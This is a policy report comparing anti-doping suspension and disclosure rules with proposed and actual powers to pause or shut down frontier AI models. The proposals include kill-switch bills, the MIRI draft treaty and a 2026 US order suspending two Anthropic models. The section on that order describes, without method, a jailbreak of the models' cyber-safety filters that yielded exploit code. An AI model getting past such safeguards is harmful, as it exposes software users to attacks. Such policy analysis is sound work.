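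A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed it in July. The bill would also require the largest developers to make sure they can shut their systems down, which no current law guarantees, according to a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A suspended athlete can comply by staying at home, but a developer can't fully comply with an order to stop a model if copies are running where it can't reach them.

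### A treaty that bans first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has published a draft treaty to prevent that. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under an international agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. Most of the draft doesn't depend on threshold findings. A developer that exceeded the limit could not defend itself by showing that its model was harmless.

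*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes several ways to stop AI work before a final decision. The most relevant is in Article IV. If the agency's monitoring of a permitted training run shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause until it considers the run safe. This is a training halt based on a threshold finding or something weaker. The draft sets no standard of proof or time limit for a pause, and it gives no specific right to appeal one, although governments can appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a run.

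The head of the agency could also lower the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. That change would expire after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. Giving an urgent rule an expiry date is sensible, and it is odd that the drafters did not do the same for the pause.

Article XI covers disputes between governments. If one suspects another of cheating, the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the executive council can investigate. The council can demand extra restrictions, require a country to give up computer chips, or call for sanctions only after it finds a violation. The article provides no temporary measure while the council decides and sets no deadline for its decision.

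Article XII fills that gap by letting any member state take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, if it has "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Outside emergencies, the state must try measures such as sanctions first. It must publicly explain the action and stop when the threat ends, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Under another clause, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This makes the evidence easier to find and, like strict liability in doping, removes any need to prove intent.

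So the draft allows action during a dispute, but the accuser decides whether to take it. If the council later concludes that the evidence was wrong, it can reprimand the attacker or recommend sanctions, but neither would restore a destroyed data centre or reverse the effects of a war. The draft's justification is that force is a last resort and that waiting for a verdict could be fatal, because a superintelligence would threaten everyone. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the danger is. Someone who shares MIRI's view might accept even quite a high rate of mistaken strikes, while someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will see a treaty that makes war between nuclear powers more likely.

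More broadly, Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead and hurt industry. They defend it on the grounds that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, that no other industry could impose such a risk, and that racing ahead is worse. They also admit that the political will does not exist yet.

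### A treaty that pauses on evidence

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) make a milder proposal in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of earlier treaty ideas. Under their "conditional AI safety treaty", developers could train models above a computing threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

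Under this proposal, whether work stops depends on a finding of danger, much as a suspension in sport depends on a positive test. But the proposal is a set of recommendations, not a drafted treaty, and it leaves the procedure for contesting a pause to future negotiators. They would have to decide whether training stops when one institute reports a danger or only when the network agrees. If the American and British institutes disagreed, for example, that choice could matter more than the threshold.

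The main objection is that the institutes may not recognise danger in time. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If that is true, a clean audit proves little, and a treaty that allows a stop only after a bad audit could allow it too late. The reply is that governments can start on audits and oversight now and adjust the thresholds as the science improves, whereas a near-total ban needs an agreement that nobody is close to signing. This is a strong political argument, but it does not really answer the technical objection, which would remain even if every government signed.

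### Evidence, time and appeal

The more detailed procedures and the 2027 anti-doping rules differ in how they balance the evidence against the length of the stop.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time limit | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-doping suspension | Positive test for a non-specified substance | Anti-doping organisation | Laboratory report and initial review | Final decision, or the longest possible ban | The organisation, then CAS |
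| EU Article 79 | Risky system, breach not corrected | National authority | Finding of a breach | None, but the Commission decides any objection within six months | National courts |
| EU Article 93 | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No separate test for withdrawal | None | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | The Secretary, then a court after a final order |
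| MIRI Article IV | Worrisome abilities or behaviour in training | International agency | Not stated | None | No specific appeal |
| MIRI Article XII | Attempt to build superintelligence | Any member state | "Credible evidence" | Until the threat ends | Executive council, afterwards |

Of these laws and proposals, only the FRONTIER Act makes the stop shorter when the evidence is weaker. The Secretary can impose a stop of 45 days based on a preliminary view, or 90 days based on a full finding. That seems a better principle than the one used in sport, where a first laboratory report can keep an athlete out of competition for as long as the case takes.

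The bill is weaker when the Secretary wrongly decides not to stop a model, because Section 8 gives nobody a right to challenge that decision. WADA appealed when Kamila Valieva was allowed to skate, but the bill has no one who could appeal on behalf of the people a dangerous model might harm. An independent tester that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but can then only wait for the Secretary to act.

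Regulators can use almost none of these powers solely because a model crosses a capability threshold. The Commission has to consider the systemic risk from a model, and the Commerce Secretary has to consider the chance that it will contribute to mass deaths. Safeguards affect both, so an AI regulator would have to judge a developer's filters and customer checks before it could impose even a temporary stop.

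## What happened when the US government suspended access to two Anthropic models in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US government had to judge the safeguards of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. The result was a worldwide shutdown of two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic agreed that their underlying technology was dangerous in the wrong hands, but disagreed with the government about whether its safeguards were good enough.

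### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because the partners use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 came with filters to block most work of that kind.

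Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of the filters (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the jailbreak on a call with White House officials on Thursday 11 June. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and by the next morning the issue had reached the top of the White House.

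The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got that Friday. A source at the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. The accounts may differ partly because officials had trouble reaching Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

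The timing of the order itself is much better documented. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company later wrote that the order took effect immediately, so it had no formal notice period. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The 90-minute figure, which comes from people on Anthropic's side, was a deadline for withdrawing the models voluntarily. Even by the officials' account, the order came less than a day after their first complaint to the company.

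### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter, quoted by Bloomberg (2026), required Anthropic to apply for a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered, for example, a Canadian working in Chicago, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff.

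American citizens and permanent residents could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him that night to say that the models would have to come offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

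Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an awkward basis for the order because the order also covered every Canadian and Briton.

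The bigger legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the user receives only answers and the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown points out that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such access. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory could copy a model by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by analogy that the regulations don't count giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer could work back from it to the source code.

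Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he argued that the legal framework was at least plausible, because controlled "technology" includes information needed to develop or use certain items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That would support a control on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, which was the fact in dispute.

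Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent.

### Two accounts of the risk

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and they imposed the controls "reluctantly". A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof".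 In the letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One accused the company of "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Some of the distrust was older. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more.

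A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call gave it no details to act on. Another told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic mainly argued that other models could do the same. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the exploit.

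Anthropic and the government were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic focused on what the bypass had actually let people do, which it said was very little. The government worried that a filter that failed on a minor request might also fail on a major one. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had unblocked only requests within that margin.

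To settle this, somebody would have to test whether the same method, or a variation on it, unlocked the serious abilities. Anthropic says it did not, and that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full abilities. Anthropic gives the more detailed account and names the models it tested, but it was testing a product it wanted back on sale.

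Outside security specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. That was two days after the order, so few of them can have had much time to study the evidence.

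### How access came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to prove that it had already dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more. The heads of the various agencies then gave their approval one by one.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of trusted partners and to let its own foreign employees use it. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could choose who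 used it. Fable 5 was for the public, so preventing misuse depended on its filters.

On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

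Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help with testing and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work it was already doing, so it's hard to tell how much it promised because of the shutdown, but the terms went well beyond repairing one fault. An anti-doping organisation has no comparable leverage, because an athlete who meets one of the Code's four grounds can have her suspension lifted without promising anything about her future conduct.

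### How the procedure compares with anti-doping

The June order is an imperfect test of the anti-doping model. Lutnick acted on national security grounds, and nobody had agreed on a threshold for the models to cross. Nobody disputed the underlying ability. Because the two sides negotiated an end to the controls, no tribunal has ruled on whether the order was right, so it can't be counted as either a correct or a mistaken suspension. The case does show how a suspension works when officials have to improvise the procedure.

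Athletes can look up whether a substance leads to automatic suspension, but Anthropic had no similar way to check how severe a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Trump's executive order on voluntary reviews was ten days old, and Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find ways around its filters. Afterwards, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, the June dispute would have been about what score the jailbreak should get, and Anthropic's tests on other models would have been directly relevant to the first criterion.

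In anti-doping, the finding comes from an accredited laboratory, whereas here it came first from Amazon, which both supplies Anthropic with computing and competes with it. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for export controls, denied that the order rested on a phone call. He said officials had based it on their own evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread, according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, but it remains unclear how much testing it had finished by 5:21 on the Friday afternoon.

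The runner also learns from her notice what the laboratory found, and she can ask for the supporting documents. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had to work from a report that it believed was the basis for the order. A company in that position may spend its first days rebutting the wrong allegation.

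The letter also contained no test for lifting the controls, which applied "until further notice". Sacks said publicly that Anthropic only had to fix the jailbreak, but Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. Under that standard, the controls would never have ended. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, what criteria he would use to restore access, how long it would take and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces their twelve questions. Most of the equivalent questions in anti-doping are settled in the World Anti-Doping Code before any athlete gives a sample.

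Lutnick imposed the controls, narrowed them and lifted them. He acted at Trump's direction, and Kessler testified that no review by other government departments took place or was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal sign-off. It is strange that imposing a sweeping restriction takes less agreement within the government than deciding a single application under it. The House members had also asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler's testimony that no review was required does not obviously answer that question.

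An independent decision-maker would have been especially useful because the government and Anthropic had already quarreled. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The order did not cover OpenAI's models, which a US official explained to Axios by saying that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Sacks denied any link with the earlier quarrel. He may well be right, but outsiders had no good way to check under the process the government used.

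The improvised procedure was faster than sport usually is. It had no deadline, yet the controls lasted only 18 days, while Peter Bol waited up to six weeks and Simona Halep 515 days. Both sides badly wanted a settlement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. A small developer with few customers might have waited much longer.

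Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants Congress to create an emergency procedure. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a review within 72 hours, followed by a temporary order that lapses unless an independent body validates the finding and the agency issues a written decision within 30 days. Those time limits would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. Rasser would also require the remedy to fit the problem, which might have prevented the shutdown. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

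### What the shutdown cost

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the harm to customers or of Anthropic's lost revenue. Anthropic wrote that the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but its older models stayed available, so many of those people could keep working with a slightly worse model. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. This is a litigant's description, and courts look for irreparable harm before granting an injunction.

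Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose serious losses when it prepared to sell shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus, seen by Reuters, lists the June controls as an example of government action that could hurt the business. The prospectus also warns of "significant reputational harm" if something similar happens again. The coverage gives no figure for what the 18 days cost. Users are also still slightly inconvenienced, because the new filter more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming.

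The order also affected companies it didn't name. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had given to the government. Kessler told the House that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review. Some European politicians responded to the order by calling for AI that Washington could not switch off.

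The security benefit is just as hard to measure. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result, but it could speak only about cases it knew of. If its tests are right, an attacker could have got the same help from other models throughout the 18 days, and closing this route achieved little. If officials were right that the bypass could lead to the more serious abilities, the shutdown may have prevented attacks. The partners who used Mythos 5 to repair their own systems lost it for at least two weeks, and nobody has counted the flaws they would have fixed.

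## What is made public before a case is decided?

Anthropic's customers learned of the June order within hours because the models stopped working. In sport, the public may hear nothing about a positive test for months, even though several sports bodies have known since the first day. Article 14 of the 2027 Code sets out whom an organisation must tell and what it may say while a case is open.

### Who hears first

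When an organisation notifies our runner of her positive test, Article 14.1.1 requires it to notify, at the same time, her national agency, her international federation, WADA and any other anti-doping organisation with a right of appeal. Under WADA's 2027 text, these bodies receive her name, country, sport and competitive level, the date and type of the test, and the laboratory's result. The organisation must then update them on the case and give them written reasons when it resolves the matter. A national agency would find it hard to suppress a case against a local star, because bodies outside the country would already know about it.

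The organisation can delay or withhold this notice only if WADA agrees in writing. WADA might agree, for example, if a secret investigation could implicate one of the bodies due to receive the notice. This exception is new, according to WADA's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a marked-up comparison of the two editions.

Under Article 14.1.4, the bodies that receive the notice may share it only with people who need to know, such as the relevant staff at the athlete's national federation or, in a team sport, her team. Each organisation must have rules for investigating and disciplining employees who leak.

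Under Article 14.3.1, the organisation running the case decides whether to publicise it. Once it has notified the runner and the other bodies, it may publish her name, the substance, the kind of violation and whether she is suspended. Two athletes with identical test results can therefore get very different publicity, depending on their sport.

Article 14.3.5 limits what officials can say after that. Neither anti-doping organisations nor laboratories may comment on the specific facts of a pending case, though they can explain the general procedure and science. They may also respond to public comments from the athlete's side. If the runner tells a newspaper that the laboratory mixed up her bottles, the organisation can answer her, but it can't discuss the evidence to correct a rival who says she has been doping for years.

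Under Article 14.3.2, the anti-doping organisation must publish the athlete's name, her sport, the rule she broke, the substance and the penalty within 20 days of a final decision that she broke the rules, unless another law forbids it. The information must stay on the organisation's website for a month or for the length of the ban, whichever is longer. Publication remains optional if the athlete is a minor, a protected person or a recreational athlete.

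### When a cleared athlete can stay anonymous

The 2021 Code lets an athlete control publication only if a tribunal finds, after a hearing or appeal, that she did not break the rules. If she broke them but bore No Fault, the organisation must still name her once the decision is final, as it would a deliberate doper.

From 2027, Article 14.3.3 requires the athlete's consent in both situations. The organisation has to make reasonable efforts to get it, and if she agrees, it publishes the decision in full or in an edited form that she approves. It can publish without her consent if people already know who she is, if it has imposed or is imposing "consequences" on her, or if it has some other compelling reason to go public. Even then, it may publish only what it needs to explain the outcome.

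The *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes considerable debate over this change, in which the drafters weighed transparency against the damage that publicity does to athletes who are acquitted or blameless. WADA surveyed more than 600 athletes and athlete commissions, and 78 per cent thought that not publishing No Fault cases would strike a fair balance. The respondents were volunteers, but they had reasons to care about both sides, because any of them could be wrongly accused or lose to a doper. To make up for some of the lost transparency, WADA added the annual anonymous list of No Fault decisions.

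The second exception could remove much of the rule's effect. The 2021 Code defines "consequences" to include disqualified results and provisional suspensions as well as bans. If organisations read the 2027 exception the same way, they could name almost any athlete they had suspended, including one a tribunal later cleared. A narrower reading would fit the drafters' purpose better, but the text doesn't require it.

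The consent rule also has a gap. It applies when a tribunal clears an athlete "after a hearing or appeal", so, read literally, it does not cover an athlete whose case ends earlier because the B sample did not confirm the A sample. Such an athlete may have the strongest claim to privacy.

### Sinner, Świątek and the ten-day rule

Tennis used to keep suspensions secret for much longer than it does now. Maria Sharapova revealed her positive test at a press conference in March 2016. According to theScore's *ITF announces end of 'silent bans' for doping in tennis*, the International Tennis Federation would otherwise have said nothing until a tribunal banned her in June. The federation then decided to announce suspensions because accusations that players were serving secret bans had damaged the sport's image.

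By 2022, the rules required the ITIA to wait at least ten days after the notice before announcing an adult player's suspension, as quoted in an ITIA policy document (2022). ITIA's *Case process* explains that the agency announced the suspension if the player did not appeal, or appealed and lost. A successful appeal ended the suspension, so the agency did not announce it.

Jannik Sinner won both of his applications to lift his provisional suspensions within days, so neither suspension became public. The ITIA (2024) first announced the case on 20 August 2024, the day after the tribunal's ruling and 138 days after his first notice. The Code entitled WADA and Italy's national agency, which could challenge the outcome, to notice at the same time as Sinner. It also allowed the ITIA to name him at any point after that, but the ITIA stayed silent because of a policy that tennis had chosen for itself.

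Iga Świątek of Poland, ranked second in the world when the ITIA announced her case, was suspended for longer. A urine sample she gave on 12 August 2024 contained a low level of trimetazidine, the drug in Kamila Valieva's case. The ITIA notified and suspended her on 12 September (ITIA, 2024), and she appealed ten days later. While the independent chair was considering the appeal, she identified the source as a contaminated batch of melatonin, a regulated medicine in Poland that she took for jet lag. A laboratory in Utah confirmed the contamination, the ITIA stopped opposing her appeal, and the chair lifted the suspension on 4 October.

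By then Swiatek had missed tournaments in Seoul and Beijing, as well as the entry deadline for a third in Wuhan. ABC News' *Why did Iga Swiatek get a one-month doping ban?* reports that she did not give the real reason for her absence at the time. On 27 November she accepted a one-month ban, with credit for the 22 days she had already served. The ITIA announced the case the next day, 77 days after the notice.

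The old rule set an earliest date for an announcement but no latest date, so the ITIA could wait for Świątek's appeal even though she was still suspended after ten days. Karen Moorhouse, the agency's chief executive, defended its handling of both cases in Tennis365's *ITIA CEO insists 'rules were respected' in handling of Jannik Sinner, Iga*. She said people had wrongly believed that the agency announced positive tests, when it announced only suspensions.

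The 2027 consent rule would probably not have kept Świątek's or Sinner's name out of the news. Świątek was slightly at fault and received a ban, which an anti-doping organisation must publish. Sinner bore No Fault, but he lost his Indian Wells results, and the ITIA could have published without his consent on that basis. If both of his positive samples had been taken between tournaments, the public might never have learned of his case.

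### Peter Bol was named before the second test

Moorhouse contrasted tennis with athletics, which announces suspensions immediately, and with team sports, some of which never announce them. In January 2023, Athletics Australia announced the suspension of the runner Peter Bol before the laboratory had analysed his B sample. The Code permitted this but did not require it.

When the B sample failed to confirm the EPO finding a few weeks later, Athletics Australia announced that too. By then, people who followed the sport had already heard the athlete's name linked with EPO, and the second result, "atypical", was much harder to explain in a headline than the first. Under the tennis rules, if he had appealed promptly and the B sample had been analysed quickly, the public might have heard nothing until the suspension was over.

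### How long should a suspension stay private?

Bol's case is the best argument for delaying the announcement. The A result is only half of the laboratory check, and the organisation has usually not yet considered the athlete's explanation. An announcement at that stage does damage that a later correction can't fully repair. If the B sample or an early application is likely to end the suspension within a couple of weeks, the public loses little by waiting.

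The case for openness gets stronger once an athlete misses an event. Świątek's absence from three tournaments needed an explanation, but secrecy meant she could give only a misleading one or none. It also meant that anyone close to her who knew why she was absent could have used that private information to bet on the results, although tennis's anti-corruption rules forbid players and their teams to share inside information.

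Rivals have a weaker claim to be told than it first seems, since they can't appeal against a player's release from suspension and knowing about it would not change the result of a match, but they do have an interest in checking that officials treat everyone alike. Under the 2026 tennis rules, the ITIA can have tournaments pay a player's prize money into escrow if the player keeps competing while a case is open. An organiser may therefore know about a positive test when the player's opponent doesn't.

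The most serious problem with the tennis approach is unequal treatment, because a player whose suspension is lifted quickly also gets privacy. Sinner applied on the day of each notice, but a player ranked 600th may not have found a lawyer by then. *Pioneering legal representation in tennis* describes a legal-help scheme run by the Professional Tennis Players Association that could narrow this gap.

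Tennis has since changed its rule. Under ITIA's *Tennis Anti-Doping Programme 2026*, the agency must announce an adult professional's suspension promptly after ten UK business days. A pending appeal no longer delays the announcement. The player can ask the independent chair for up to ten more business days, or longer for good cause, to have a suspect product analysed. According to ITIA's *Summary of changes to Tennis Anti-Corruption Program (TACP) and Tennis Anti-Doping Programme*, a suspension stays private if the only reason for it is that the player's mental health has delayed the case.

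The new rule would probably not have made Sinner's or Świątek's suspensions public any earlier. Sinner's suspensions ended well within ten business days. Świątek's tenth business day was 26 September, but she would have had extra time because she was having a product tested. Her suspension was lifted on 4 October, before the extended deadline would have passed. The change mainly affects players who appeal without a product to test.

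In an early example, two lower-ranked players tested positive for clostebol, the steroid in Sinner's case, and were suspended from 14 April, according to ITIA's *Karlis Ozolins and Daniil Kakhniuk provisionally suspended under Tennis Anti-Doping Programme* (2026). The ITIA announced the suspensions on 12 May, four weeks later. That delay is longer than the basic period, so a chair may have granted one or both players extra time.

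The 2026 rule seems better than either immediate publication or the old open-ended delay, because it gives an athlete time to correct an obvious mistake and then no longer leaves the decision to publish to officials. It's odd that the Code, which harmonises so much else, leaves this to each sport.

### What governments and AI companies disclose now

A regulator can't keep a broad deployment pause secret, because users notice when a model stops working. A training halt is much easier to hide, because outsiders find out only if the developer or the regulator announces it or somebody leaks it.

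Even when a pause is visible, the government may say very little about it. The Commerce Department did not publish its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and the public first heard about the order from the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that such private letters were already fairly routine. The department had used them to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before imposing broader public rules, but had never used one to cut off a product for every foreigner in the world.

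The dispute became public despite the secrecy, because journalists obtained parts of the letter and both sides talked to the press. Just Security argued that the department could end speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps needed to fix it and whether other models had the same weakness. The department could have done this without publishing the jailbreak.

Some of the rules are secret as well. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing AI models before release. Keeping rules secret is harder to defend than keeping a particular case secret. WADA publishes its rules in full, including its standards for laboratories. An AI agency has good reason to hide its exact test questions, but much less reason to hide its thresholds or the procedure for disputing a result.

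Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security-sensitive information they obtain from companies, but it does not stop them from issuing warnings. A national authority that restricts a risky system under Article 79 must tell the Commission and the other member states what the system is, what the alleged breach and risk are, and what the company said in its defence. This is close to the notice that sports bodies receive under Article 14.1.1 of the World Anti-Doping Code. The Commission must also publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but Article 93, which gives it its main power over those models, does not itself require it to announce a restriction.

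Outside evaluators can publish within limits set by the companies they examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, gives six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These terms are reasonable for routine reports but would work badly in a dispute over a threshold finding, because the company contesting the finding could also redact the evidence for it.

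In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

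That case did not involve a disputed threshold finding, but it shows how much a company can usefully say without publishing a method. Network operators learned which standards were still safe and had a reason to switch sooner. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid after a briefing from the United States, so the public did not have to rely only on the two companies. But the statement did not prevent alarm. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit, which relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Listing what is not affected, where that is safe, can prevent a good deal of panic.

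### Analysis: who should learn what, and when

No government has adopted a disclosure schedule for disputed threshold findings. The schedule below is this report's own analysis, adapted from Article 14 and the AI cases above. It assumes a treaty that lets other governments object to a decision.

| Stage | Treaty parties | Rival developers | Users | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the finding | Developer, threshold, date | Warning about any shared flaw | Nothing | Nothing |
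| Deployment pause begins | Scope and reasons | Public notice | What has stopped and what still works | Model, threshold, scope, next decision date |
| Training halt begins | Scope and how inspectors will check it | Warning about any shared flaw | Nothing | Notice after ten working days |
| Final decision | Full reasons, without dangerous methods | Lessons for their own tests | Whether and how access returns | Outcome and edited reasons |

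Treaty parties need early notice for the same reason WADA does, because a government can't use its right to object if it doesn't know about the case. But governments also compete, and some would like to steal a model that finds software flaws better than their own experts can. The developer may need a few days to tighten its security before other countries learn what the model can do. The treaty should therefore copy the Code's exception, with any delay approved in writing by the treaty's central body, because the developer's own government might want to keep the case secret from other countries permanently.

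Rival developers should hear quickly about a problem that their own models may share. In June, Anthropic found that several other models could do what the jailbreak had made Fable 5 do. Software companies handle similar problems through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher warns the affected companies privately and publishes only after they have had time to fix the problem. Rivals don't need to know at that stage that a competitor has halted training. They might use the pause to get ahead, although with so few frontier developers they could probably guess which one an anonymous warning was about.

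As soon as a deployment pause begins, users such as hospitals need to know which functions have stopped, whether they can still retrieve their data and when the next decision is due. The public notice should go out at the same time and, if the developer disputes the finding, it should state that. Delaying the notice would not protect anyone's reputation, because the outage itself would start rumours.

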